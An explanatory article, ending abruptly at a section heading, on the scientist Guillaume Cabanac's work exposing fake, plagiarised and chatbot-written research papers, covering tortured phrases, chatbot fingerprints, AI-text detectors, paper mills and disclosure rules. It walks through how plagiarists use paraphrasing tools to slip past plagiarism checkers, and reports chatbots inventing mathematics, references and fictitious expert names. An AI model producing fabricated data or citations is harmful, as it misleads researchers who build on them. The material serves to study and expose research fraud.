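# Guillaume Cabanac on generative AI and the integrity of science

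## Who is Guillaume Cabanac, and what had he found before ChatGPT?

Guillaume Cabanac is a professor of computer science at the University of Toulouse, in France. He searches published research for papers that are fraudulent, copied or meaningless, and he runs a public website, the Problematic Paper Screener, that lists what he and others find. Since 2021 he has argued that machine-written text endangers the scientific literature. OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 made that argument more pressing, but he had formed most of it earlier, while studying much cruder tools.

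His doctoral thesis was about how groups of people annotate digital texts, and the university hired him in 2009. Hautemulle (2022), in *Guillaume Cabanac tracks fake science*, a portrait for the French research agency CNRS, quotes him as saying that his research needs only a pencil, a notebook, a computer and an internet connection. He has repeatedly worked with Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble who was hunting computer-generated papers years before Cabanac joined him, and Alexander Magazinov, a Russian mathematician who worked at the software company Yandex. The journal *Nature* put Cabanac on its list of ten people who helped shape science in 2021 and nicknamed him the "deception sleuth". CORDIS's *2021's 10 most influential people in science* points out that the journal describes the list as "not an award or a ranking".

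In May 2022 the Institut Universitaire de France, which gives selected academics time for research, granted Cabanac a five-year chair. His application, *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (2022), divides the work into two parts: finding and removing bad papers already in print, and stopping new ones from being published. He often uses the metaphor of pollution. He told the French science site Le Blob that a student or colleague may build on a bad paper without knowing it, and then fail because the brick underneath was crumbling.

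### How a paper gets into print, and out again

To publish a result, a scientist sends a manuscript to a journal. If an editor thinks it merits consideration, the editor asks a few specialists to read and criticize it, which is called peer review. The author then revises the manuscript, and the editor accepts or rejects it. Computer science conferences review papers in a similar way and publish them in volumes of proceedings. Reviewers normally see only what the author chose to send, so they can judge whether a paper makes sense much more easily than whether anyone did the work it describes.

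A journal can retract an unreliable paper by issuing a formal notice that readers should no longer rely on it. It can also attach a milder warning, called an expression of concern, while it investigates. Anyone can comment on a published paper on the website PubPeer. Journals don't have to act on these comments, but editors sometimes do. Cabanac had written 200 of them by the time he applied for his chair, and some led to retractions.

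Universities and governments reward researchers for the number of papers they publish, which creates demand for papers with no research behind them. Businesses called paper mills produce these pseudo-scientific articles and sell places on the list of authors, a trade Cabanac describes as "industrialised ghostwriting". Because they work in bulk, they tend to reuse a template. Cabanac saw this in cancer research when he, Labbé and the Australian oncologist Jennifer Byrne checked the genetic sequences reported in 3,400 papers and found errors in about a fifth. Most of the suspect papers followed the same pattern, describing the effect of some gene on some organ or disease, with the names changed.

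### SCIgen, a joke that people used in earnest

Machine-written papers began as a prank in 2005, when three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote SCIgen, a program that produces random computer-science papers complete with graphs and citations. Their aim, according to MIT CSAIL's *SCIgen* page, was "to maximize amusement, rather than coherence". They sent two of its papers to a conference that they suspected of having no standards. The organisers rejected one and accepted the other as a "non-reviewed paper", MIT News' *Prank research paper makes the grade* reported at the time. The hoax therefore showed that the conference would accept a paper without reviewing it, not that reviewers had read nonsense and approved it.

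SCIgen works from a grammar, a set of hand-written sentence patterns with blanks in them. To fill one opening pattern, the program picks an activity, an adjective and a noun at random from its lists, and might produce "The simulation of compilers is a confusing challenge." Because the lists are finite, the output is easy to recognise. Labbé, Labbé and Portet, in *Detection of computer generated papers in scientific literature*, counted about 1,540 different words in a typical 10,000-word stretch of SCIgen text, against almost 2,180 in genuine computer-science papers. SCIgen papers also share so much vocabulary that a program can group them separately from other papers.

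Some people nevertheless used SCIgen to pad their publication lists. In February 2014, the publishers Springer and IEEE began removing about 120 generated papers from their databases after Labbé pointed them out, according to Physics Today's *More than 120 fake science papers removed from databases* (2014). Springer then paid for a doctoral student in Labbé's team, and a free detection program called SciDetect came out in 2015.

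Cabanac and Labbé searched the literature for wording typical of SCIgen's grammar and reported the results in *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature* (2021). They found 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers. The publishers had formally retracted 12 and quietly deleted 34. The other 197 were still available, some of them for sale, with no warning. That is only about 75 per million papers in computing, but it is hard to excuse, because anyone who reads a paragraph of SCIgen can see that it means nothing. Someone had also added genuine references to some of the papers. The databases that rank scientists count a citation from a nonsense paper as much as any other, so these references could still benefit the scientists they cited.

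### From copied text to tortured phrases

Stealing real text gives a more convincing paper than SCIgen can, but publishers use plagiarism checkers, which look for strings of words that match earlier publications. A paraphrasing tool gets round these checkers by replacing words with synonyms.

In *Tortured phrases*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) set one rewritten passage beside its source, the abstract of a study of Turkish posts on Twitter. The abstract describes the "processing and classification of tweets" and lists "Random Forests" among its methods, a standard technique that combines the votes of many decision trees. A plagiarist would reuse the abstract roughly as follows.

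1. Copy the abstract and paste it into the tool.
2. Let the tool replace the words. "Processing and classification" becomes "preparation and characterization", "accuracy rates" becomes "exactness rate", and the random forest becomes an "arbitrary timberland".
3. Paste the result into the new manuscript. A checker that looks for matching strings now finds very little, even though the percentages from the original study are all still there.
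4. Submit it without reading it through.

The last step gives the plagiarist away. "Arbitrary" is a fair synonym for "random" and "timberland" for "forest", but "random forest" is a fixed technical term, and nobody in the field would swap its words for synonyms. The three researchers named such substitutes "tortured phrases". Their best-known example is "counterfeit consciousness", for artificial intelligence. Others are "flag to clamor", for signal to noise, and, from medicine, "bosom peril", for breast cancer.

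Pesquisa FAPESP's *Bad translations signal misconduct in scientific articles* attributes the tortured phrases to translating a text out of English and back again. The trio did not rule this out, but they also tested a simpler explanation. They typed the correct terms into Spinbot, a free website that rewrites up to 10,000 characters at a time, and it produced the tortured versions. The experiment shows that a free synonym-swapper is enough to produce the phrases, but not which tool any particular author used. The paper that reused the Turkish study also contains a passage rewritten from a different abstract, in which "CNN", short for convolutional neural network, had become "Cable News Network". This error suggests that the rewriting involved more than swapping synonyms.

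### The trouble at *Microprocessors and Microsystems*

The trio had come across their first tortured phrases by chance. They then found more by snowballing. A paper with one odd phrase often contains others, so they searched for each new phrase they found. On 25 May 2021 they searched Dimensions, a large database of scientific papers, for 30 phrases. The search returned 860 articles, by Pesquisa FAPESP's count, and the journal with the most was *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, with 31. It is an established journal that dates from 1976 and belongs to Elsevier, one of the largest scientific publishers.

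To find out whether the 31 oddly worded papers were just bad luck, Cabanac and colleagues collected the records of 1,078 articles that the journal had published since February 2018. The dates were strange too. The median time from submission to acceptance fell from 161 days for the 2018 to 2020 volumes to 25 days in early 2021, while the number of articles nearly tripled in a year. Papers also moved through the journal in batches. One group of 30 arrived within a day of each other in November 2020, and their revision and acceptance dates were just as close together.

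Of the 404 papers that the journal accepted in under 30 days, 394 had authors at institutions in mainland China, compared with fewer than one in ten of those that took more than 40 days. The trio took this as a sign that the journal handled the two groups differently. A single paper mill with a way into the journal would produce much the same pattern. They also suspected a mill, because the questionable papers shared an outline and often used the same colours in their diagrams.

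The trio then read some of the papers. One, on nursing after heart-valve surgery, contained a circuit diagram and a garbled description copied from a web page about a water-leak detector. Another cited works that do not exist. A third, on landscape planning, referred to a "Theorem 1.2" that appears nowhere in it. The trio documented problems like these in eight papers and also ran an early AI-text detector over the journal's abstracts. By mid-June 2021, nobody had commented on any of the 1,078 articles on PubPeer.

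The trio put the number of questionable articles at around 500. That figure rests mostly on 389 papers that the journal had accepted in under 30 days, plus others still waiting for a volume, and nobody had read them all. Fast acceptance is only grounds for suspicion, as the trio themselves said of such hints, but the eight papers are damning whatever the total.

Elsevier had separately reached a similar view. On 12 July 2021, the date on the trio's paper, Retraction Watch's *Elsevier says integrity and rigor of peer review for 400 papers fell* (2021) reported expressions of concern covering six special issues and as many as 400 articles. Special issues collect papers on one theme, and journals often have outside guest editors run them. Elsevier said that the journal's own editor had raised concerns that spring, and that a configuration error had let papers through without the editor's final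 approval. The error explains why the final check was missing, but not why the guest editors had accepted the papers. The trio added in a comment below the article that ordinary papers in the same volumes had similar faults.

The cleanup took years. Pesquisa FAPESP reported that Elsevier had retracted or removed 165 articles, but in March 2023 the public Retraction Watch Database listed only five retractions from the journal. Elsevier issued a collective notice, *Retraction notice to the articles published in the Special issue Signal Processing* (2023), later that year or close to it, and more followed in 2024.

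In September 2021, Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature slaps more than 400 papers with expressions of concern* (2021) described a second mass warning, this time by Springer Nature. Cabanac had helped expose that case too, at the *Arabian Journal of Geosciences*, where he again found that the time to acceptance had dropped suddenly and sharply.

### How common was it?

By 2022 the screener was checking new papers against 550 tortured phrases, most of them the finds of about fifty volunteers. Hautemulle gives the number of papers with at least two:

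| Year of publication | Papers with two or more tortured phrases |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 416 |
| 2019 | 638 |
| 2020 | 1,135 |
| 2021 | more than 1,500 |

Requiring two phrases excludes most innocent mistakes, and on reassessment at least 98% of the papers that met this requirement proved to be real plagiarism. The number of these papers more than tripled in three years, far faster than science as a whole grew. Part of the rise could come from the method, if the volunteers mostly read recent papers and so collected the phrases that recent tools produce. The count is also a minimum, because it misses plagiarists who proofread their text and remove the phrases.

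Nearly six million articles were published in 2021, so 1,500 comes to somewhat under 3 in 10,000. To people who think this negligible, Cabanac answers that nobody would put up with three crashes in every 10,000 flights. But when others took his findings as proof that no scientist deserves to be believed, he told Le Blob that it was *only* 3 in 10,000, and that talking about the dust was better than sweeping it under the carpet. The two answers are compatible, since a rare fault can still do harm where people rely on the faulty paper. The comparison with air crashes is a stretch, though, because most bad papers do no comparable harm.

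Sixteen months before ChatGPT's release, Cabanac and his colleagues ended the abstract of their 2021 paper with a warning that "Deception with synthetic texts threatens the integrity of the scientific literature." They used "synthetic" for both rewritten text and text that a language model had composed from scratch. They had firm evidence of the rewriting but said they had no "definitive proof" of the rest. In his chair application of November 2021, Cabanac judged AI text generation "not mature enough yet to produce sound scientific texts", but he feared that better models would encourage dishonest authors. He and his co-authors also expected that any attempt to screen for synthetic text would set off an arms race.

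## Why does he say generative AI makes fake papers harder to detect?

Cabanac caught users of paraphrasing tools by searching for the tools' mistakes, such as "arbitrary timberland" for "random forest". ChatGPT seldom makes that kind of mistake and will normally use the correct term. It is built on a large language model (LLM), a program that is trained on large amounts of text and writes new text on request.

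1. The older tools left nonsense in the papers, and investigators could search for it.
2. An LLM writes fluent text with the usual technical terms, so the nonsense disappears.
3. What remains is chatbot text that a user has copied by accident, such as the label of a button.
4. Only careless users leave such text in, so the papers that investigators catch are a small part of those that people produce.

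He has kept to this view for years. Duboust, in *As new tools flourish, AI 'fingerprints' on scientific papers could damage trust*, quoted him in 2024 as saying that he detected only "a tiny fraction of what I assume to be produced today". In 2026 he said in CNRS's *When AI threatens the very foundations of scientific knowledge* that AI texts are "hard to distinguish from those written by humans", so he relies on the leftovers, which he calls a smoking gun. The total in the first quotation is, as he says, an assumption. Investigators can check the first three steps by looking at papers, but the fourth depends on the number of careful users, who by definition go undetected.

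Investigators also lose more than a search term in the second step, because a tortured phrase was a sign of copied text as well as of software. Fluent English is not a sign of either, since it can come from an honest author who had help with the language or a dishonest one who had help with everything.

### What careless users leave behind

In 2023 ChatGPT had a button labeled "Regenerate response" that asked for another answer. A user who copied an answer in a hurry could easily copy the label too. Retraction Watch found that by October 2023 Cabanac had used PubPeer to report more than 30 papers containing the two words, not counting those in predatory journals, which charge authors and check little. He had also found nine papers with the phrase "As an AI language model, I …". Investigators call such leftovers chatbot fingerprints.

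One of the 30 papers was about cleaning contaminated soil with renewable energy. It appeared in *Environmental Science and Pollution Research*, a Springer Nature journal, with "Regenerate response" at the end of a methods section. Cabanac suggested that a paper mill might be behind it. He had some reason for suspicion, since he and Magazinov had found dozens of dubious papers in the journal and had alerted its editor the year before. But the phrase doesn't prove that a mill produced the paper, because a researcher who had asked ChatGPT to tidy up a paragraph could also have left it in.

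Cabanac noticed the same label in another paper, published in *Physica Scripta*, and its authors admitted that they had used ChatGPT to help draft it. The publisher, IOP Publishing, retracted the paper because they had not declared this, according to Futurism. The omission broke the publisher's rules, but it is less serious than inventing results.

"Utilization of E-commerce for fossil fuels allocation and green recovery", published in 2023 in the Elsevier journal *Resources Policy*, is more troubling. Several chatbot phrases led Cabanac to the paper, but they show only where some of the words came from. He also found that its equations made no sense, which using a chatbot to polish the English would not explain. The chatbot or the authors may have invented the mathematics, but either way nobody who understood it had checked it before publication. Elsevier told *Nature* that it was aware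 of the problem and was investigating.

Others have since taken up the method. Retraction Watch's public list, *Papers and peer reviews with evidence of ChatGPT writing*, relies on Cabanac's search strategy. Its 92 entries, including one duplicate, range from conference papers and preprints to a doctoral thesis from New Jersey and an encyclopedia article on superconductors. The *Resources Policy* paper is number 54 and is not marked as retracted. The page also recommends Academ-AI, Alex Glynn's collection of suspected undeclared AI use. Glynn has analysed its first 768 examples, most of which he recognised by similar stray chatbot wording. Some came from highly respected publishers.

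A publisher can also remove a fingerprint after publication. Cabanac pointed out on X that Elsevier had altered a published paper containing "Regenerate response", and Predatory Publishing's *Elsevier changed a published paper without any explanation* criticised the publisher for doing so silently. Anyone who searches for the phrase after such a change will miss the paper. The method also depends on the software companies, because a button with a new label leaves a different trace.

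### Why the counts cannot measure the problem

Someone could look at the same fingerprints and conclude that hardly anything is wrong. In March 2024 The Scholarly Kitchen (2024), a blog about academic publishing, reported searches for three stock chatbot phrases in the Dimensions database. Of the 19 results, 15 were articles about ChatGPT or AI, where there was good reason to quote the phrases. That left four suspicious papers out of nearly 5.7 million, or 0.00007%.

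The sum is correct, but it counts only papers in which an author pasted one of three particular sentences and the co-authors, reviewers and editors all overlooked it. The blog presented the figure as the rate at which these phrases slip through, and mentioned that Retraction Watch's longer list then had 77 items. Neither number measures how many authors used a chatbot and deleted the evidence.

Andrew Gray, a librarian at University College London, studied writing style across the literature and estimated that authors had used AI to polish at least 60,000 papers. His method depends on words that chatbots overuse. For example, "delve" appeared 349 times in the biomedical database PubMed in 2020 and 2,847 times in 2023, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing* (2024). Such an increase is good evidence about the literature as a whole,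 but finding the word in any one paper is poor evidence of AI use, since people wrote "delve" before chatbots did.

Cabanac found 30 papers to Gray's 60,000, or one for every 2,000, which supports the claim that fingerprints miss almost all AI-assisted writing. The share of fakes they miss is unknown, because Gray's count includes more than fakes. He told Duboust that copyediting alone can leave the traces he counted, and that he did not know how much of the work an LLM had done in each paper. If 1% of the 60,000 were fraudulent, and all of Cabanac's 30 were among those 600, he had caught 5% of the fakes. If 20% were fraudulent, he had caught at most 0.25%. Nobody knows which figure is nearer the truth, and some of the 30 may well be sound research by people who copied carelessly.

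More recent figures suggest much wider use. According to Physics World, Yi Bu and Yongyuan He of Peking University analysed more than 5.2 million papers published in 5,000 journals between 2021 and 2025, and found a sharp rise in AI-assisted writing in every discipline, notably physics. They also checked some 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, or 0.1%, included a statement that the authors had used AI. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) put this at one in 40 of the papers suspected of AI writing.

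If one suspected paper in 40 contains an admission of AI use, and 0.1% of all papers do, then about 4% of the papers since 2023 are suspect. By the first quarter of 2025, 0.43% of papers contained an admission, which would make about 17% suspect if the ratio of one in 40 still held. Both rough estimates depend on the accuracy of the software that the two researchers used to judge which papers were AI-written.

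Scientists also use these tools honestly, so none of this is an estimate of fraud. Bu told The Scientist that researchers find them valuable for overcoming language barriers, and Cabanac, who is not a native English speaker, uses the translation program DeepL himself and corrects its mistakes. But the spread of honest use supports his argument that fake papers are getting harder to detect. When few scientists used chatbots, chatbot-style writing was a reason to check a paper more closely, and it becomes a weaker reason as more honest authors use them.

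### Can software recognise the text instead?

The loss of tortured phrases would matter less if AI-text detectors, which estimate from wording or word statistics whether a machine wrote a text, worked well. In 2021, while investigating the journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov tried the GPT-2 Output Detector. OpenAI had released this free program alongside GPT-2, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT. The detector gives each text a score between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that a machine wrote it.

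Cabanac and colleagues ran it on the abstracts of the 389 papers that the journal had accepted in under 30 days, and on five other sets for comparison.

| Abstracts | Number | Share scoring 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|
| *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, accepted in under 30 days | 389 | 81% |
| Same journal, older volumes, slower acceptance | 50 | 16% |
| Journals of SIAM, a respected applied mathematics society | 50 | 0% |
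| The same SIAM abstracts, machine-translated into Chinese and back | 50 | 20% |
| A Chinese journal, machine-translated into English | 50 | 36% |
| Elsevier articles of 2021 in all fields | 139,236 | 3% |

Fifty abstracts is a small sample, so the trio worked out how far chance might have distorted each result. They used the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which gives a margin of error ε that holds at every cut-off score at once:

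ε = √( ln(2/α) / 2N )

N is the number of abstracts and α is the accepted risk that the margin fails. The trio wanted to be 95% confident about all six sets together, so they divided the remaining 5% by six and set α at 1/120. The margin is 8.4 percentage points for the 389 suspect abstracts and 23.4 for a set of 50. The smallest gap between the suspect abstracts and another set is 45 points, with the translated Chinese abstracts. The two margins add up to less than 32, so chance does not explain the difference.

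Something was odd about the 389 abstracts, but the detector could not show what. Translating the SIAM abstracts, all written by people, into Chinese and back raised the share of high scores from zero to 20%. Many honest scientists write in their own language and translate. The trio also had no comparison set of abstracts that they had put through a paraphrasing tool. One would have been useful, because the rest of their paper suggests that some of the authors used such a tool. The abstract about Turkish tweets scored 0.02% in its original form and 59% after a plagiarist had rewritten it. The 81% could therefore reflect rewriting, translation, text composed by a language model, or some mixture.

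The detector was also erratic. It gave a score of 1.5%, indicating almost certain human authorship, to a garbled passage about robot football in which the "climate changes" and robots "peruse" their surroundings. The trio acknowledged that a text with a high score might be scientifically sound. They asked anyone who offers a detector to state how often it flags human writing and how often it misses machine-generated text, and to include a reason with each verdict. OpenAI had advertised an accuracy of about 95% for its detector without separating the two kinds of error. When a paper is flagged for a chatbot fingerprint, the fingerprint itself is the reason, and anyone can open the paper and read it.

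Later detectors aimed at ChatGPT did better on narrow tasks. Chemistry World described one built for chemistry papers that correctly classified between 92% and 98% of introductions from three journals it had not been trained on. This counts against Cabanac's claim if he means that nothing can distinguish AI-generated text from human writing, but he may mean only that a reader can't.

That level of accuracy still causes problems in practice. Scientists publish about 119,000 articles and conference papers a week, according to an investigation Cabanac co-wrote, quoted in the Cambridge blog post *Fake papers abound in the literature* (2025). A detector that is wrong about 2% of them would make some 2,400 mistakes every week. If most papers are honest, most of those mistakes would be accusations against honest authors. A publisher could accept this if a person checked each case before anyone acted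 on it, but the checking would take time.

Labbé has a more basic objection. In December 2023 he told SciencePOD's *Detecting fraud in scientific publications* that detecting ChatGPT's use in a text is "in itself, of no use". He regards using ChatGPT to turn clumsy sentences into correct English as perfectly ethical, and says that investigators should find out whether the science is any good, which even a flawless detector would not show. Cabanac's practice differs somewhat, since he reports fingerprints on PubPeer whether or not he has found anything else wrong. But Labbé does treat fingerprints as clues that a human has to follow up, which is what Cabanac did with the equations in *Resources Policy*. The Conversation's article about their screener, *Problematic Paper Screener* (2025), describes the challenge as finding the cases where a chatbot did more than edit the language and generated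 content, "essentially fabricating data".

### What is known about the paper mills

Paper mills, which sell fake papers, have the most to gain from fluent fake text. Labbé told SciencePOD that they can use ChatGPT "as a boost for productivity". This is plausible, since mills that once had to steal and disguise text can now generate new text that a plagiarism checker can't match to a source. But Labbé was describing what mills can do, and evidence of what they actually do is harder to find.

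Cabanac and Labbé spent six months investigating paper mills with Frederik Joelving, a contributing editor at Retraction Watch, and published the results in The Conversation in January 2025 as *Fake papers are contaminating the world’s scientific literature, fueling a corrupt industry*. The shorter version, GIJN's *Telltale Data Signs of Bogus Scientific Papers and Fraudulent Academic Research*, reports that publishers had by then retracted about 55,000 papers for various reasons, while people who screen the literature thought that as many as several hundred thousand fakes might be in circulation. At the publisher Taylor & Francis, none of the 175 ethics cases that reached the integrity team in 2019 involved a paper mill. In 2023 the team received almost 4,000 cases, and half involved paper mills.

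The shorter version attributes none of this to generative AI, but some readers made the connection anyway. *Fake papers abound in the literature* introduced the investigation as being about the number of papers "that are now AI generated". The dates are a reason for caution, because the mills were flourishing before ChatGPT appeared in the last weeks of 2022. Adam Day, whose London company Clear Skies makes software for spotting fakes, estimated that mills had produced as many as 2% of the scientific works published that year. Chatbots may have made the mills' work cheaper and harder to trace, but these figures don't show by how much.

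The investigation also describes a paper that was caught without textual clues. Frank Cackowski and Steven Zielske, cancer researchers in Detroit, tried to follow up a 2018 study of a little-known molecule and found no sign of the link the paper reported. Zielske then noticed that two graphs, supposedly of different cell lines, were identical. The journal retracted the paper for falsified material. Cabanac's argument is about text, and generative AI has so far done less to hinder investigators who check images, numbers or genetic sequences. Labbé expects that to change because newer models can generate data and graphs as well as text.

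### Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen

In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) described a trace that Cabanac's argument does not allow for. They asked 20 versions of commercial LLMs to make up experts, and found that the models kept producing the same names. When asked for one expert, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 named an Elena Vasquez in 66% of its answers. When asked for two, it paired her with a Marcus Chen 23% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash included an Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers.

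The pair then looked for these names on academic papers. They came across the titles of two journals that don't exist, and searched for both on Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. They found 1,655 records with invented publication details. The uploaders had dated them between 2020 and 2023, but 99% were registered in March and April 2026. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, although the search had not included her name. The trio had used a similar snowballing method to collect tortured phrases.

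Fluent models produce patterns that an investigator can search for, even when the user has been careful with copy and paste. This weakens the third step of Cabanac's argument, though it is unclear by how much. Fewer than 5% of the Zenodo records carry the most common name, and fake journals and false dates exposed the rest. Real people are called Elena Vasquez, so an investigator also has to check that nobody of that name works in the stated field at the stated institution. As Maiberg (2026) points out in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, Zenodo gives an identifier to anything that a user with a free account uploads, so these papers did not have to get past an editor or reviewer.

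The names are also becoming less common, though unevenly. Elena Vasquez appeared in only 6% of the answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later model, but still appeared in 30% of those from Claude Opus 4.5. Brzozowski told Maiberg that it may soon be harder to tell from a name which model wrote a text, because the invented experts are now all over the web and other models are learning from it. Looking for invented names also doesn't help detect papers that paper mills sell to their ordinary customers, who pay to have their own names on them.

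## What does he ask of authors, reviewers and publishers?

Cabanac does not ask authors to give up AI. In his October 2023 interview with Retraction Watch about the soil-cleaning paper, he said that programs have helped people write for decades, and mentioned that he had used DeepL for translations and corrected the results. He objects when a chatbot "elaborates things that were not in the head of the researchers". He called this "the tipping point", giving the examples of fabricated data and references to works the authors had never read.

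### Who had the idea, or who checked it?

Taken literally, the tipping point depends on where an idea came from, but his examples suggest that it depends on whether researchers did the measuring and reading their paper relies on. Fabricated data are worthless because nobody measured anything, whether a computer or a researcher made them up. An unread reference is a problem because the author doesn't know whether it supports the claim.

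In 2023 the difference hardly mattered, since much of what a chatbot added on its own was wrong, but it matters now. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) presents an algorithm whose core an internal Claude model found with no human input. The 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The algorithm refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Many results in computer science rested on that assumption. According to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), OpenAI released its own refutation that month, with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The idea behind Anthropic's algorithm had not been in any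 researcher's head, so by Cabanac's literal wording the paper is unacceptable. Yet the result is correct, Anthropic stated where it came from, and a reader can check the proof without trusting whoever found it.

Checking is therefore the better test for a proof, and Cabanac himself uses it for translations. It isn't enough for data. A table of measurements is a report that somebody measured something, and invented numbers aren't measurements, however carefully someone rereads them. Cabanac's wording is right for data because their origin does matter.

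*When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) proposes a rule that covers most of this. At least one author must be able to understand, justify and defend each claim, even if they could not have produced the result from scratch. An author may have a model collect possible references, for instance, if they then assess each one. If the model's list determines which sources count, the author has handed over a judgment and needs to check it properly. The rule is stricter than requiring a correct result, because a proof checked only by a computer could be correct even if no author could defend it. Cabanac's 2023 remark doesn't settle that case.

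### Declaring the use of AI

Publishers mostly ask the simpler question of whether authors disclosed their use of AI. Cabanac described the rules in a May 2025 talk to the scientific committee of the University of Toulouse's health faculty. According to the minutes, *Compte rendu de la Comité Scientifique de la Faculté de Santé* (2025), he said that some publishers allow ChatGPT if authors mention it in the acknowledgments or the methods section. A chatbot cannot be a co-author. The medical journal JAMA has a box for authors to tick if they used ChatGPT, and some institutions forbid it altogether for fear of leaking valuable research.

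The minutes record the ban on chatbot co-authors but not the reason for it. The usual reason is that an author takes responsibility for the work, which a program cannot do. Neil Levy has objected that in large collaborations no human can answer for the whole paper either. Mirończuk accepts the point and asks each author to answer only for their own part, which a chatbot still cannot do.

IOP Publishing retracted the *Physica Scripta* paper over its authors' undeclared use of ChatGPT. Kim Eggleton, the publisher's head of peer review and research integrity, called this "a breach of our ethical policies", Futurism reported. Neither Futurism nor the University of Lausanne's UNIRIS mentions anything wrong with the results, so the paper may have been retracted even though its authors had not crossed Cabanac's tipping point. Someone who thanked ChatGPT in the acknowledgments but invented the data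 would have complied with the disclosure rule. Claudine Pique, the scientific integrity officer of the CNRS, says the problem is failing to declare AI, not using it. Cabanac's standard is more demanding, because declaring the use of AI does not excuse an invented reference.

### How many authors comply?

The rule has spread quickly. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), the study that found 76 declarations in some 75,000 papers, also examined the policies of 5,114 leading journals. In January 2025, 3,556 required authors to declare AI use, 27 banned it, two allowed it without a declaration, and the rest had no policy. By October almost 800 more required a declaration. Yet AI-assisted writing grew just as fast in journals with a policy as in those without. About two-thirds of the 76 declarations appeared in journals with a policy, but about 70% of all the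 journals had one, so there is little sign that the policies made authors more candid. Some policies may have been too new to have an effect.

However, the figure of 76 is probably too low. He and Bu searched the methods and acknowledgments, but many journals ask for a separate statement just before the references. Others collect the declaration during submission, where readers never see it.

Publishers can see those answers. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues counted them at 13 JAMA Network journals, which have required authors to answer a question about AI since 2023 (*Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*). Authors declared AI use in 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts, and the monthly rate rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025. At 49 BMJ Group journals, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues found declarations in 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts from 2024 (*Authors Self-Disclosed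 Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*). Most of the authors who declared AI use there had used it to improve their writing.

Actual use is far higher. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimated it for open-access biomedical papers from words that LLMs favour. Suppose that a share q of papers contains such a word, and that the trend before ChatGPT would have led to a share p. The share β of papers written with some help from an LLM is then at least

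β ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p)

In December 2025, half of the abstracts contained the word "these", against an expected 33%. Dividing the 17-point excess by the 67% expected not to contain the word shows that an LLM had helped with at least 25% of the abstracts. A single word misses many papers, but nearly every paper edited by an LLM contains at least one word from a longer list, so using that list brings the minimum close to the true share. For full papers that month, the minimum was 89%. The method assumes that people's own vocabulary followed its earlier trend, though some may have picked up words from chatbots. It also counts papers in which an LLM helped with only one paragraph.

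The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) ran a detector over manuscripts sent to ten of its journals and found AI-generated text in 23% of the abstracts from 2024, according to Evanko and Di Natale in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*. The detector had flagged only 0.22% of abstracts from before ChatGPT, so false alarms explain very little of the 2024 figure. Evanko and Di Natale's summary gives no disclosure rate, but Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, quotes a *Nature* report that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their use of AI, although the AACR requires it.

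Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, found a much lower rate for *JAMA Network Open*. Only six of the 195 articles their detector flagged, or 3.1%, acknowledged help from an LLM with the writing. But those 195 are only 2.7% of the articles they checked, and the detector had flagged up to 2.2% of articles in some months before chatbots became popular. Many of the 195 could therefore have been flagged by mistake, and their authors would have had nothing to declare.

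Even authors who want to disclose their use of AI may not know what to write. According to *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), 35 of 65 computer science conferences have a disclosure policy, but none of the field's four major societies specifies in its policy what details a declaration should give. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE, 2026) expanded its guidance on AI in January. If nine papers in ten have had some help from AI, readers learn almost nothing from a bare statement that the authors used it. A statement of what the AI did and how the authors checked it would be more useful, and would also show which side of Cabanac's line they were on.

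### Does disclosure penalise people who write in a second language?

He and Bu suggest that some authors don't disclose their use of AI because they fear that reviewers will doubt their originality or treat them more harshly. If they are right, disclosure mostly harms people who write in a second language. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that authors had used LLMs for 37% of the 2025 papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% of those from other countries. A reader commenting on Cabanac's 2023 interview complained that publishers sell language editing but don't ask authors to declare it.

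There is some evidence for the stigma. Mirończuk describes an experiment by Niszczota and Conway, who asked 402 Americans to judge a researcher for delegating part of a project. The participants thought it less acceptable to delegate to a language model than to a doctoral student, and expected the model to do worse work. But they were members of the public, and they weren't told whether the researcher checked the result. At the AACR, editors were more likely to reject a manuscript before peer review if it contained AI-generated text, wherever its authors worked. That could be prejudice, or weaker papers may contain more AI-generated text.

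Cabanac's distinction answers part of the objection. A Japanese chemist who has a program correct her English and then reads the result is doing what he does himself. David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini have turned much the same distinction into a rule. As Mirończuk summarises it, authors must disclose AI that produces evidence, analysis or content affecting the conclusions, but may choose whether to mention editing. The chemist would then not have to disclose her use. Under the broader rules that many journals have now, she still has to name ChatGPT in her acknowledgments, and a reviewer who doesn't share Cabanac's view may hold it against her.

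### The reviewers

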